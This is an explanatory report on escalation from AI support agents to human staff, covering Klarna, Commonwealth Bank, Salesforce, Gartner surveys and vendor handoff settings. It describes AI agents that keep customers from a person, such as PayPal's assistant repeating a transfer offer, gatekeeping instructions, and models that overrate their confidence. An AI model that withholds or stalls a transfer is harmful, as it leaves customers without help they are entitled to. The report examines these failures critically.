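# Whether customers can still get help from a person once AI handles frontline support

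## What is an escalation path, and when is it meaningful?

Frontline support is the first point of contact for customers who have a question, problem or complaint. It used to be a person on the telephone or in a chat window, but at many companies it is now an AI agent, a system that uses a language model to converse with customers and can often act for the company, for instance by issuing a refund. Human agents, whom the company employs or contracts, handle the cases that the AI agent cannot settle. The escalation path is the whole route by which such a case gets from the AI agent to a person who can deal with it. The handoff is the moment on that route when the conversation and its record pass to a human agent.

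Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026. Half of them find support easier when a company uses generative AI, and 87% call it essential that such a company also offers a human agent. A company can meet this demand by adding a button to a help page, but customers who press it may not get useful help.

### Support before AI agents

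Companies have long arranged support in tiers. ITIL (2011), the glossary of a British set of guidelines for running IT services, defines first-line support as the bottom level in a hierarchy of groups, where each higher level has more specialist skills, or more time or other resources. Callers first reached a phone menu, which used their key presses or spoken commands to route them to a queue for the first tier. Specialists and supervisors sat behind that tier, and larger firms also had a team for formal complaints.

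EGI's *Escalation*, a glossary entry from a European computing federation, defines escalation as a change of responsibility, either to someone with more authority or to someone with different competencies or privileges. In the glossary, functional escalation passes a case to a team with more expertise, while hierarchic escalation brings in more senior managers. The definition matters because a conversation can move to a new person without any change in responsibility or privileges.

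Customers sometimes had to escalate even when the first tier was human. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, describe support organisations that limit how much first-level staff may pay out, so a customer who wants more has to take the claim higher. Their research covered more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel, and most of the call centres had at least two levels of agents, according to *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), a popular account of the work. One Indian call centre, which served a seller of language courses, forbade its Level 1 agents to offer any refund. They could send a replacement or look up an order, but a caller who insisted on a refund had to ring the US headquarters during business hours.

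*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how customer support changed at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. A rule-based chatbot used to sort inquiries by type and send those it could not resolve to human workers, who typed their replies while following decision trees. In May 2024 Alibaba developed an AI agent that could handle standard chats on its own. During the company's trial that August, such chats made up less than a tenth of the volume, and a designated worker monitored each one.

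When an AI agent takes the first tier, software often decides which cases reach a person. First-tier employees used to make that choice, and even those with no power to pay out could notice that a case was odd and pass it on. The work that reaches people also gets harder. ICMI, a training body for contact centres, illustrates this with a hypothetical team that handles 100,000 calls a month at six minutes each, or 10,000 hours. If AI takes away 60% of the calls, conventional planning would cut the hours to 4,000. But because AI takes the easy calls, the remaining 40,000 might average nine minutes and require 6,000 hours, leaving the team a third short. ICMI does report that handling times are rising where companies have automated successfully. Tim McDougal, who leads Deloitte's contact centre practice, told CX Dive, a trade publication, that at some clients, in extreme cases, staff now face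 "edge case after edge case".

### The helper, the supervisor and the person on request

"Human in the loop" can describe jobs that look nothing alike from the customer's side.

ASAPP, a software vendor, sells an AI agent that consults a human expert when it needs judgement and then continues the conversation itself, so the customer never talks to the expert. ASAPP's product page, *HILA™ workflow*, advertises this as a way to increase containment, the share of contacts that end without a human agent, whether or not the problem was solved. ASAPP's *Human-in-the-Loop Agent (HILA)* lists other settings for the same product, in which a person can approve each reply before it is sent or take over as a live agent. Consulting an expert out of the customer's sight may well produce a right answer faster than a transfer would, but the customer cannot correct what the AI agent told the expert or insist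 that it consult one.

The Taobao workers supervise the AI agent. They follow its chats on a dedicated screen, and because nobody can read everything, an algorithm also flags chats at risk of going wrong. When either the worker or the algorithm triggers a takeover, the worker finishes the chat, so the customer does get a person. The EU's AI Act has a related duty of human oversight, which is meant to let people monitor, override and stop a high-risk AI system.

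Another role is the person a customer can ask for. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), separates this role from the others in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) uses "human involvement" for a person's part in making the decision and "human intervention" for a review that the affected individual can demand afterwards. Even careful spot checks do not count as intervention, because the individual does not start them. An escalation path can begin with a flag or with a customer's request, but one that begins only with a flag fails every customer whose trouble the monitoring misses.

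### The conditions of a meaningful path

An escalation path is meaningful if the customer can find it, get through in reasonable time, and reach someone who knows the case and has the authority, time and skill to change the outcome. The path can work even if the customer doesn't win, as when a reviewer who could grant a refund looks at the evidence and refuses again.

A hypothetical customer's parcel never came, but the AI agent refuses her a refund because the courier's record reads "delivered". Her path to a person can fail at any of the conditions.

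A customer may never find the escalation path if the help page lists no human option and the AI agent mentions one only after she has typed "representative" several times. Soni (2026), in *Your Bot Just Became a Legal Problem*, a trade magazine article by an employee of the software vendor 8x8, tells companies to go through their own support process as a customer would, and to count it as a gap if reaching a human takes more than two steps after the AI fails. The two-step limit is a rule of thumb, but the test takes almost no effort.

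A customer may also find the option to reach a person and still not get through. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, by the consumer advocate Christopher Elliott, describes the case of Amy Pollick, whose PayPal account had been emptied by hackers. The company's AI assistant could not process Pollick's request and offered a human instead. Pollick typed "Yes", and the assistant repeated the offer word for word, four times in all. Pollick spent two weeks trying to recover $125 and got it back only after Elliott contacted PayPal. A reasonable time to reach a person depends on the stakes. The ICO allows an organisation up to a month to answer a request for human intervention, which may be soon enough for someone refused a loan but is too late for a traveller at a departure gate.

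If the customer reaches a person who knows nothing about her parcel, she has to explain the problem again. Current products can at least give that person a record of the conversation. Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce pass on the conversation history, and Intercom's Fin can add a summary. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), which reviews these products, finds evidence that the record arrives but none that the person receiving it has understood it. If that person has no time to read the record, the customer is little better off than she was without it.

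In other cases, the human agent understands the problem and agrees that the courier's photograph shows somebody else's door, but cannot issue a refund. CX Network, a trade publication, calls this kind of transfer "only a more polite delay". An AI agent may already be able to make small refunds, so a human agent with the same limit or a lower one can offer the customer little more than sympathy. At Taobao, the same standard procedures apply whether the AI or a person finishes the chat, so a human takeover does not by itself increase what the company will grant.

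Finally, the human agent needs enough time and skill to solve the problem. An agent who has the power to refund may also have a target of four minutes a call, or may never have handled a courier dispute, and so may just read the AI agent's answer back to the customer. One of Elliott's readers could not get a doctor's appointment corrected because the staff member kept repeating a single documented phrase. The reader thought a bot would have done about as well.

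Lawmakers and regulators have written down parts of this test. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed in May 2026, gives consumers a right to "meaningful human review". As Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, summarise the definition, the reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- consider the primary evidence
- have training for the review
- not default to the system's output
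- have information about the system's inputs, limitations and principal factors.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets criteria for human involvement similar to these and adds that the person must step in while the result can still change. Both texts concern weighty decisions, such as those about credit or insurance. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the act, limits the right to such fields, which do not include missing parcels.

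California's Assembly Bill 1609, which became law in September 2026, covers ordinary support at large companies. *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the June text, describes a conspicuous way to request a human agent, followed by a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to fix an appointment within one business day. That text defined a customer service agent as a natural person who provides direct service or support for the business, but did not require that person to be able to resolve anything. An industry coalition under CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, asked the legislature to clarify whether any live representative would do, or only one qualified and able to resolve the issue. Colorado's definition, by contrast, describes a capable reviewer but doesn't address the wait to reach one.

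### A chain of tolerable steps

The conditions multiply. Suppose 1,000 customers have a problem that the AI agent cannot solve. Of these, 80% find the option to reach a person, 75% of those who find it get through, and 70% of those who get through meet someone with the authority to change the outcome:

1,000 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 420

The three numbers are invented, but none would look alarming in a monthly report, and together they leave 580 people without help. Of these, 200 never find the option, 200 find it but do not get through, and 180 speak to someone who cannot do anything for them. The calculation also overstates how many people get help, because it leaves out two of the conditions. If the staff member knows the case nine times in ten, and has the time and skill nine times in ten, the number helped falls from 420 to 340.

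Improving only one step has a limited effect. Raising the success rate of authority, the weakest step, by ten percentage points increases the total from 420 to 480. To serve 900 of the 1,000, a company would need each of the three steps to work about 96.5% of the time.

The losses are easy to overlook because each percentage applies only to the people who got through the previous step. Suppose there were 10,000 contacts, and the 1,000 are those the AI agent didn't solve. Six hundred customers reach a person, so the containment rate is 94%. But the 9,400 "contained" contacts include 400 from customers who still have their problem. The resolution rate, the share of contacts in which the company solved the customer's problem, would not count these 400 as solved, but it is harder to measure. A survey sent only to customers who spoke with a human agent would miss them. Counting repeat contacts,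 where a customer returns about the same problem within a set period (Wang and colleagues use seven days), catches customers who try again but not those who give up.

### Kept, hollowed out or removed

After a company automates its frontline support, its escalation path may be kept, hollowed out, or removed. It is kept if customers can still reach a person able to change the outcome, hollowed out if it exists on paper but seldom leads to such a person, and removed if there is no route to a person at all. No exact number separates a kept path from a hollowed-out one. A path that serves only 50 of every 1,000 customers who need it is hollowed out, but one that serves 420 hardly is, even though it fails most of them.

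Removal is easy to spot, but the other two states look the same on an organisation chart. In both, the chart shows a support team, a manager, and a line from the AI agent to the team. Every position in the chain above could be filled, but the chart would not show how long the queue is, how large a refund the team may approve, or how many customers hung up before reaching the team.

Conversation records can mislead in the same way. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into programs, includes a classifier that checks whether an AI agent's reply connected the customer with a human. It counts a live transfer, opening a ticket for a human specialist, or telling the customer that a human agent will be in touch. This is a sensible way to check whether an AI agent escalates when its policy requires it to, but it wouldn't show whether the escalation path works, because a company could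 score perfectly even if nobody ever called back.

Judging whether an escalation path is meaningful requires following cases to the end to see which customers reached a person, what that person could do, and how often the outcome changed. Reversal rates need careful interpretation. The ICO advises organisations to track the results of human reviews, and treats frequent reversals as a possible sign of a problem in the automated system. If reviewers never reverse a decision, the system may be excellent, or the reviewers may lack the power to overrule it.

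## What have companies done with their human agents after automating?

Few companies publish what happens to customers their AI agent cannot help. More companies announce how much work the AI agent does and how many human agents they still need, and much of the public debate relies on a few of these announcements. The best known are from Klarna, a Swedish payments company; Commonwealth Bank of Australia; and Salesforce, which makes software for sales and support teams. All three kept human agents. Surveys of service managers suggest that most other companies have too, and that cuts as deep as Salesforce's are unusual.

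### Klarna

Klarna put an AI assistant built on OpenAI's technology into its customer chats in early 2024 and published results after a month. According to the announcement, reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's support chats, which Klarna equated to the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and finished in under two minutes instead of 11.

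Some people took the announcement to mean that Klarna was laying off staff because of AI. CX Dive reports that Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, has acknowledged their anger but says the company laid nobody off and simply stopped using outsourced agents. Those agents worked for other companies, so their departure would not have reduced Klarna's own headcount.

At least one early user reached a person easily. According to Fortune (2025), technology writer Gergely Orosz tried the assistant in 2024 and found that it recited the documentation and then quickly passed him to human support. Orosz was unimpressed and called it a filter in front of customer support. But a customer with an unusual problem may be better off with a mediocre bot that quickly transfers them to a person than with a more capable one that keeps them in the automated chat.

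In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was hiring so that customers could always talk to a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Fortune reported that Klarna had started with two freelance agents and a pilot that let people choose their own schedules and work from anywhere in Sweden, with pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41). Klarna hoped such recruits would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it still outsourced. The chatbot continued to handle two-thirds of inquiries, CX Dive reported at the time.

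Siemiatkowski later told Big Technology, a newsletter, that the headlines about a reversal were wrong. The AI agent was handling about 1.3 million errands a month, which he equated to the work of about 800 people, and Klarna was hiring people for the more demanding conversations that it used to outsource. The AI agent could now also tell customers why Klarna had rejected them for certain services. An explanation may be enough for some of these customers, but those who think the rejection was a mistake need someone who can reconsider it.

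By November 2025, Klarna's estimate had risen to the work of 853 full-time agents and savings of about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). Klarna was still recruiting people in February 2026, when the trade outlet CX Foundation (2026) reported that it was inviting its most passionate customers to work part-time in support, as part of a two-tier service in which AI provides the basic level and people look after "VIP" customers. If Klarna decides who is a VIP by how much they spend, a customer with a small purchase and a hard problem could be left with the AI agent. *Klarna's AI Customer Service Roadmap* (Wilson, 2026) describes a division that depends more on the problem, in which AI does the repetitive work and customers can reach people when their needs become complex, sensitive or critical to the relationship. Klarna was moving towards this model in July 2026.

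### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. HR Leader, an Australian trade publication, put the total at 90 jobs, including the 45 in direct banking. The Finance Sector Union objected to the cuts and accused the bank of quietly moving work to India.

The dispute was about how many calls the bank was getting. According to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, while the union said calls were increasing and took the case to the workplace relations tribunal. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’* (2025) reports as fact that calls rose and that managers had to roster overtime. Both claims may be true, since a bot can take 2,000 calls a week off human agents while other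 causes push the total up. In that case, a bank that planned its staffing only around the calls the bot handles would be short of people.

In August the bank reversed its decision to cut the 45 jobs and told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that it had been wrong to declare them unnecessary. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank said its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The employees could stay in their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave.

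Most of the coverage was about jobs, and only the overtime hints at what callers experienced. The bot triages incoming calls, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, so callers reach it before any of the 45 employees. Keeping those employees should shorten the wait for a person, but it doesn't help a caller the bot misunderstands.

### Salesforce and other large cuts

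Salesforce sells an AI agent called Agentforce and began using it on its own help site in early 2025. CX Dive reports that in August its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the support workforce had shrunk from about 9,000 people to about 5,000, which is a cut of about 44%. He also said that the AI agent and human agents had each handled about 1.5 million customer conversations, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*.

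What happened to the 4,000 is only partly clear. CX Dive lists Salesforce among the companies that laid off customer service workers. Salesforce (2026) says it moved "hundreds" of support engineers to growing parts of the business and left other vacancies unfilled. Those hundreds cannot account for most of the reduction, and Salesforce gives no breakdown of the rest.

Among the employees Salesforce profiles, Kristen Chuck had spent more than eight years in technical support before becoming a success architect, who advises customers on using the product, and Sarah Thakkar had spent seven years as a developer support engineer. Ankita Piludaria moved from technical support to contract renewals, where she can spot a technical problem that is putting a customer off and knows how to solve it or where to send it. The moves may have been good for all three, and perhaps for customers who now get advice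 before anything breaks, but a support team would want people with that much experience for its hardest cases.

Salesforce reports that Agentforce went on to handle 2.6 million conversations with a resolution rate of 63%, and that customers were as satisfied as with human agents. That leaves about 960,000 conversations that Agentforce didn't resolve. Some of those customers presumably reached a person and others may have given up, but the resolution rate doesn't show how many did either. Salesforce sells Agentforce, so it has a commercial reason to present these figures favorably.

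Other companies have made large cuts, but less detail is available about what remained. Sky, the British broadcaster and broadband provider, cut 2,000 contact centre jobs in 2025 in a restructuring driven by AI, according to CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds*. CX Dive reports that Atlassian, a software company, laid off customer service workers, citing efficiencies from AI.

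### What service leaders report

Gartner has repeatedly surveyed the managers in charge of customer service about what they are doing with their staff, most recently 275 of them. Kathy Gibson of IT-Online reported the staffing results in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (2026) and the financial results in *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (2026).

| When Gartner asked | Leaders | Staffing so far | Plans |
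|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Gartner) | 163 | – | 95% plan to retain human agents |
| September–October 2025 (Gartner, Gartner) | 321 | 20% had cut agents because of AI; 55% had stable staffing and more customers to serve | Over 80% expected fewer agents within 18 months |
| July–August 2026 (Gibson, Gibson) | 275 | 21% had cut agents because of AI; 7% had rehired after earlier cuts | 11% plan to rehire within 18 months |

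The share of organisations that had cut agents because of AI was effectively the same in the last two surveys, at 20% and 21%. Even with random samples, each figure would have a margin of error of four to five percentage points. Yet in autumn 2025, more than four in five leaders expected to have fewer agents within 18 months. Those reductions could still come by spring 2027, but there was little sign of them by summer 2026.

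The cuts were also moderate in size. Organisations that cut agents because of AI cut 16.7% of them on average over 18 months. If all the organisations surveyed were the same size, and the others made no such cuts, the total would be 0.21 × 16.7%, or about 3.5% of all their agents. Salesforce's cut was more than two and a half times the 16.7% average.

Companies shrink their support teams more often through hiring freezes, transfers and attrition than through layoffs. In the 2026 survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze, 39% were moving human agents to other business units, and 20% were using forced reductions. Gartner (2026) reports that in the autumn 2025 survey, 63% were reducing their frontline staff by not replacing people who left, while 31% had made layoffs in response to AI or planned to by early 2027.

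The 63% is hard to reconcile with the 20% of the same leaders who said they had cut staff because of AI. Some leaders may have counted reductions that were still under way, or that they did not attribute to AI. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, said in February 2026 that the broader economy had influenced most of the recent reductions.

Automation may also have reached fewer customers than Klarna's figures suggest. In a 2026 survey, Gartner found that only 7% of customers had used a company's chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent service contact, although 49% would have been willing to. Only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If most customers still use other channels, that would help explain why most companies still need their agents.

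Only 4% of the customer service organisations in the 2026 survey had achieved the return they expected from AI. Ross warns that a company may cut staff because of the results it expects, then find that the AI cannot handle the volume or complexity of the work and that the remaining staff cannot handle the rest. Customers who need a person would still have a human team to contact, but it may be too small to help them.

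All of these figures come from managers describing their own departments, and Gartner sells advice to those managers. The surveys are better evidence than a collection of news stories, but they measure staffing and provide little evidence of whether customers get help.

### Forecasts of abandoned cuts and rehiring

Gartner's forecasts have attracted attention alongside its survey results, and the two are easy to confuse. The main ones are:

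- By 2027, half of the organisations that expected to cut their service workforce significantly will abandon those plans (Gartner, June 2025).
- By 2028, no Fortune 500 company will have fully eliminated human customer service (Gartner, September 2025).
- By 2027, half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles (Gartner, February 2026).
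- By 2029, employers will rehire 30% of the employees whom they dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost, unless they overhaul their workforce planning (Gartner, October 2026). This covers every kind of job, not only customer service.

The rehiring forecast from February 2026 can be compared with the summer's results. Of the 275 leaders, about 58 worked for organisations that had cut agents because of AI, and about 19 worked for organisations that had rehired. If all 19 were among the 58, a third of the organisations that cut agents had rehired by the summer. Rehiring at ten more of them would bring the share to half, and about 30 leaders reported plans to rehire.

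Ross says these early signs support the forecast, and it could well come true. But the 19 may include organisations that had cut staff for reasons other than AI, some organisations planning to rehire may have already done so once, and the plans run into early 2028. It is also unclear from the question about rehiring whether the new staff do similar work.

A forecast that counts companies that rehire agents can come true even if few people get their jobs back. A company that dismisses 1,000 agents and rehires ten counts the same as one that rehires all 1,000. Klarna's pilot, which had two freelancers, would also have counted as hiring human agents. The forecast for 2029 avoids this problem because it counts employees.

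### Which paths survived?

All the companies described here have kept some way for customers to reach a human agent. Few large companies seem to remove this option, since 95% of leaders in Gartner's 2025 poll planned to keep human agents. Small firms could behave differently.

The evidence that customers can still reach a person is strongest for Klarna. Its chief executive has publicly promised that option, the company has recruited people to provide it, and an outside user, Orosz, got through quickly. However, Orosz's test was in 2024, before Klarna introduced its two-tier service. Salesforce also appears to have kept the option, since people still handled about half of its conversations after most of the cuts. Commonwealth Bank kept the 45 employees it had planned to cut, but it is unknown how easily callers can get past its bot. For Sky and Atlassian, the size of the cuts doesn't show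 whether customers can still reach a person.

Even for Klarna and Salesforce, the label "kept" is provisional, because neither company's figures show how often a human agent changed the outcome or what those agents had the authority to grant. A company could make the same announcements even if its human agents were hard to reach or able to do little for customers. A count of PayPal's employees, for instance, would not have revealed Amy Pollick's trouble in reaching one.

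Total headcount doesn't show how many agents are left to help customers. A company that moves 60 of its 100 human agents to selling renewals can truthfully report no job cuts, but it has only 40 left for support, fewer than a company that dismisses half of its 100. In the 2026 survey, 71% of leaders were shifting agents into different roles within service and support, and 39% were moving them out of the department. In the autumn 2025 survey, 85% were adding new duties to frontline jobs. Some of those duties may help customers with hard problems, but selling or reviewing help articles leaves agents less time to answer customers.

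A smaller team may still serve customers well if the AI agent actually solves the simple problems and the company allows for the longer time each remaining case takes. The team may even do better than before if the company gives it higher refund limits. Outsourcing makes staff cuts even harder to count, because a company that stops using a contractor can lose hundreds of human agents without dismissing any of its own employees.

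### Why reversals get so much attention

The press has presented Klarna and Commonwealth Bank, two of the three best-known cases, as companies that tried AI and went back to people. In the 2026 survey, only 7% of leaders reported any rehiring. The share is higher among organisations that had made staff cuts, perhaps as high as a third. Organisations that made no cuts had nothing to reverse, and reporters had little reason to write about them.

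Commonwealth Bank's reversal was also unusually easy to report because it involved an identifiable group of 45 workers, a union that wanted publicity, a tribunal case and an admission of error by a large bank. A company that freezes hiring and lets agents leave one at a time gives reporters no comparable event to cover, even if it loses far more of them. Klarna's case drew attention because the company had advertised a year earlier that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, so recruiting even a handful of people looked like a reversal.

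Research firms have also encouraged the story that companies are rehiring human agents. In June 2025 Gartner was offering clients a report titled "Rehiring Human Agents to Replace AI is 2025's Latest Trend", more than a year before it found rehiring at 7% of organisations. Gartner has also presented the same data under different headlines. Its release dated 27 April 2026 led with the 31% of leaders who had made or planned layoffs (Gartner), while the version dated a day later led with the 85% who were expanding their agents' responsibilities.

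News coverage can also understate how often companies reverse their cuts. A company that confidently announced it was replacing staff with AI has little reason to publicise hiring them back, and if it uses new job titles, as Gartner predicts, outsiders may not notice. Such quiet rehiring would probably still be less common than quiet attrition, which 63% of leaders reported in autumn 2025.

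## How does an AI agent decide to pass a case to a person?

A company that keeps its human agents decides which customers the AI agent will pass to them mostly in the settings of the software it buys. The public documentation for Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Intercom's Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce describes the choices. In each product, something in the conversation triggers the handoff. The software then looks for a person or a queue and sends along a record of the conversation.

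### What starts a handoff

The simplest trigger is a customer asking for a person. According to Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, Fin transfers the customer immediately if the request is clear. If the customer only types "agent" or "support", asks how to contact support, or tries to get a person right after Fin introduces itself, Fin offers a transfer that the customer has to accept. Companies can also write instructions in ordinary language that delay the transfer, for instance by having Fin collect details first. But Intercom warns that Fin may not follow an instruction to withhold a transfer from someone who clearly asks for a human.

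Agentforce Voice, Salesforce's telephone product, also transfers callers to a person on request by default. Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff* treats this as a limitation, because the AI agent can't gather information first, and explains how to make the transfer conditional. One sample instruction allows a transfer only after the caller has given an email address, and another only after the AI agent has opened a case. Salesforce says such instructions make the AI agent a "high-level gatekeeper". They probably save the human agent a minute or two, but a caller whose email address the software keeps mishearing would never reach a person.

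A company can also decide in advance that certain cases go to people. Microsoft explains that whoever builds an AI agent in Copilot Studio can add a transfer step to any topic. Fin's rules use data about the customer or the conversation, so a company can transfer every bug report, every order above a certain value or every VIP customer to a person. When a rule matches, Fin doesn't try to answer the question. These rules work predictably as long as the software classifies the conversation correctly. If it files a complaint about a missing parcel under "order status", a rule for missing parcels won't apply.

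Other handoffs start because the AI agent can't interpret a request or find an answer. Copilot Studio can begin one when it can't identify what the customer wants, and Fin adds a button for reaching a person when it can't find an answer. Fin can also hold back a reply and ask an employee for input when its confidence falls below a threshold the company sets. In that case Fin keeps the conversation, much as ASAPP's product does when it consults an expert out of the customer's sight.

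A model's confidence is an unreliable basis for this decision. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested eight language models on four datasets and found that most overestimated their own accuracy. Even when the models were told how accurate their predictions would be, instead of having to estimate it, they escalated at very different rates for the same accuracy. Some did not consistently escalate less as accuracy rose. If a support product relies on the model's own judgement, switching models could change how many customers reach a person, even if the company's rules stay the same.

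Repetition is easier to detect. Fin offers a transfer when a customer repeats themselves across three turns. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a second program that watches the AI agent instead of the customer, and calls a person if the agent keeps making the same request to another system, takes unusually long, or faces a task that needs fine judgement. In its experiment, the success rate rose from 75.8% without the monitor to 83.6% with it. However, the monitored agent handed over only three of its 517 runs, and only one of those counted as a success, so handoffs can't explain the improvement. The unmonitored runs averaged about ten microseconds, far too short for a language model to answer anything. The triggers are sensible, but the experiment provides little evidence that they work.

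Finally, an agent may pass on a case because the customer is frustrated. Fin looks for strong frustration or anger, though it may try to solve the problem before it offers a person. Intercom says this is intentional, because escalating too early makes Fin less effective. But Wang and colleagues found that human takeovers at Alibaba worked much less well once frustration had built up. Frustration is also hard to judge from text, partly because some customers stay polite however badly things are going. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), which describes an AI agent that sorts urgent cases, reports that automated and human ratings agreed 76–92% of the time on objective criteria but only around 60% on qualities such as empathy and frustration.

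### Missed cases and false alarms

Every trigger that relies on detection misses some customers who need a person and transfers some whom the AI agent could have helped.

Suppose 1,000 of a company's 10,000 customer contacts need a person. The company can set its detector loosely, so that it catches 80% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,000, or strictly, so that it catches 50% and wrongly flags 2%.

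| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who need a person and get one | 800 | 500 |
| False alarms | 900 | 180 |
| Total cases sent to staff | 1,700 | 680 |
| Customers who need a person and are missed | 200 | 500 |

The strict setting cuts the staff's workload by 60%, but 300 more customers who need a person don't reach one. It still looks better on most dashboards because the containment rate rises from 83% to about 93%, and the share of transfers that staff would call justified rises from 47% to 74%.

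The loose setting sends staff 1,020 extra cases to help 300 more customers, or 3.4 cases per customer. If a case costs the company $6, helping each of these customers costs about $20. That is worth spending if the customer would otherwise lose a $500 refund, but not if the question was about a $3 voucher.

To minimize expected cost, an AI agent should transfer a customer when the chance that they need a person, multiplied by the loss if they don't get one, exceeds the cost of the transfer. If a transfer costs $6 and the loss would be $60, the agent should transfer the customer at any chance above 10%. If the loss would be $600, the threshold falls to 1%. An agent that uses a single threshold for all contacts will therefore transfer too few customers with serious problems, too many with trivial ones, or both.

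A better detector eases the trade-off because it can catch more cases with fewer false alarms. It also helps that customers the detector misses can still ask for a person themselves. A company whose AI agent transfers people as soon as they ask can therefore set its detector to flag fewer cases than a company whose agent makes them argue first.

The vendors mostly advise companies to escalate less. Intercom recommends writing escalation instructions for the narrowest possible situations and offering a person sparingly, since most customers accept the offer even when Fin could have solved the problem. Microsoft's *Topic escalation analysis* describes the ideal goal as raising deflection, the share of queries that the AI agent answers without a person.

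Not every way of reducing the escalation rate helps customers, though. In an example from Microsoft, a company reads ten conversations about order status that ended with a human agent. In seven, the customer's package was missing, and the AI agent had only recited the order information. Microsoft suggests adding a topic for missing orders, which could help those seven customers. Making the transfer harder to trigger would have reduced the escalation rate just as much without helping them.

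### Where the case goes, and what happens when nobody is free

Even when an AI agent escalates a case, the customer may not reach a person. In Intercom's Fin, rules and instructions determine when to escalate, and a separate workflow determines what happens next. In one of Intercom's examples, customers on a paid plan go to a "Tier 2 Support" inbox, while those on the free plan get a message encouraging them to ask in the online community. A company can also have the workflow close the conversation for certain groups of customers.

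Agentforce has more steps. Salesforce's *Support Agentforce Service Agents* sets them out for companies that let another firm's contact-centre system do the routing:

1. Agentforce sends a routing request that names the flow, or set of routing instructions, to use.
2. The other system runs the flow, or sends the case to a fallback queue if that fails.
3. The flow picks a human agent or a queue.
4. The system creates a work record once it finds someone who might take the case.
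5. It reports to Salesforce whether the routing succeeded.

The fallback queue is a useful safeguard, provided that somebody is watching it.

Companies also have to decide what happens when the support team is busy or has gone home. They can have the AI agent stop offering transfers. A code sample in Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* makes the escalation tool available only during business hours, so the agent can't transfer anyone outside those hours. Fin doesn't offer a transfer if the company hasn't set up a destination for it, and the conversation ends with what Intercom calls a "get more help" outcome. Withholding the offer avoids a false promise, but a customer who is locked out of an account at 11 p.m. still needs to know when a person will be back.

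Another option is to try several queues. Salesforce's *Automate This!*, a guide for administrators, shows how to check whether a queue has available human agents before sending a chat there. The check counts agents as available even when they already have as many chats as they can take. A customer could therefore be sent to a queue where everyone is busy while another team is free.

Copilot Studio can also open a ticket or schedule a callback. For many problems, a callback at a fixed time is better than an hour on hold.

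When Fin asks staff for input and nobody responds in time, the company can have it wait indefinitely, hand the case to a person or team, or send its latest draft and carry on. With the last setting, Fin sends a reply it had held back because of low confidence, even though no one has read it. Intercom advises teams that can't always answer in time to choose the handoff instead.

### What the human agent receives

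Copilot Studio can send labelled facts along with the conversation history, such as the customer's language, the last topic and the phrases the customer used. The AI agent's builder can also add a private message for the human agent. When a company starts the handoff through Intercom's programming interface, Fin instead summarises the chat by default, opens a new conversation with the summary as an internal note and closes the original, according to Intercom's *Escalate to a human*.

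Agentforce can also record why the customer wanted a person, but Salesforce describes this "Escalation Reason" field as an optional extra that the company using Agentforce has to build. Intercom's developer documentation shows that the reason is also optional in the status messages Fin sends to other software.

Xu's list of what a handoff should include is more demanding: the full chat, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task when it failed, and an explanation of why the AI agent stopped. For the hypothetical customer in the first section whose parcel never came, a summary of "customer requests refund, order shows delivered" would be accurate but nearly useless. The human agent also needs to know that she disputes the delivery and that the courier's photograph shows somebody else's door.

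Details can get lost even when the software sends everything it has. If two topics in Copilot Studio store information under similar names, the more recent value takes priority. A customer who asks about two orders could reach a human agent whose screen shows only the second order number, though the first would still be in the transcript. Companies with a support system that Copilot Studio doesn't connect to directly have to build an adapter, which could also lose details. Microsoft provides a sample message they can start from.

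Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, argue that handoffs fail partly because they lack a common format. Companies write their own handoff code, and some systems record an AI agent's deliberate decision to decline a case the same way as a timeout. Their draft protocol would log declining, escalating and handing over as separate events. That would help a company find out why its handoffs fail, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone reads the handoff notes.

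*Understanding-First AI Engineering* points out that people can find an explanation clear, and feel confident about it, without understanding it. One design it proposes includes a "tested handover", in which the recipient has to show understanding before taking over. The paper is about fields such as energy research and public investment, but a support team could do something similar in half a minute by having the human agent restate the problem and letting the customer correct it.

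### Requests that go nowhere

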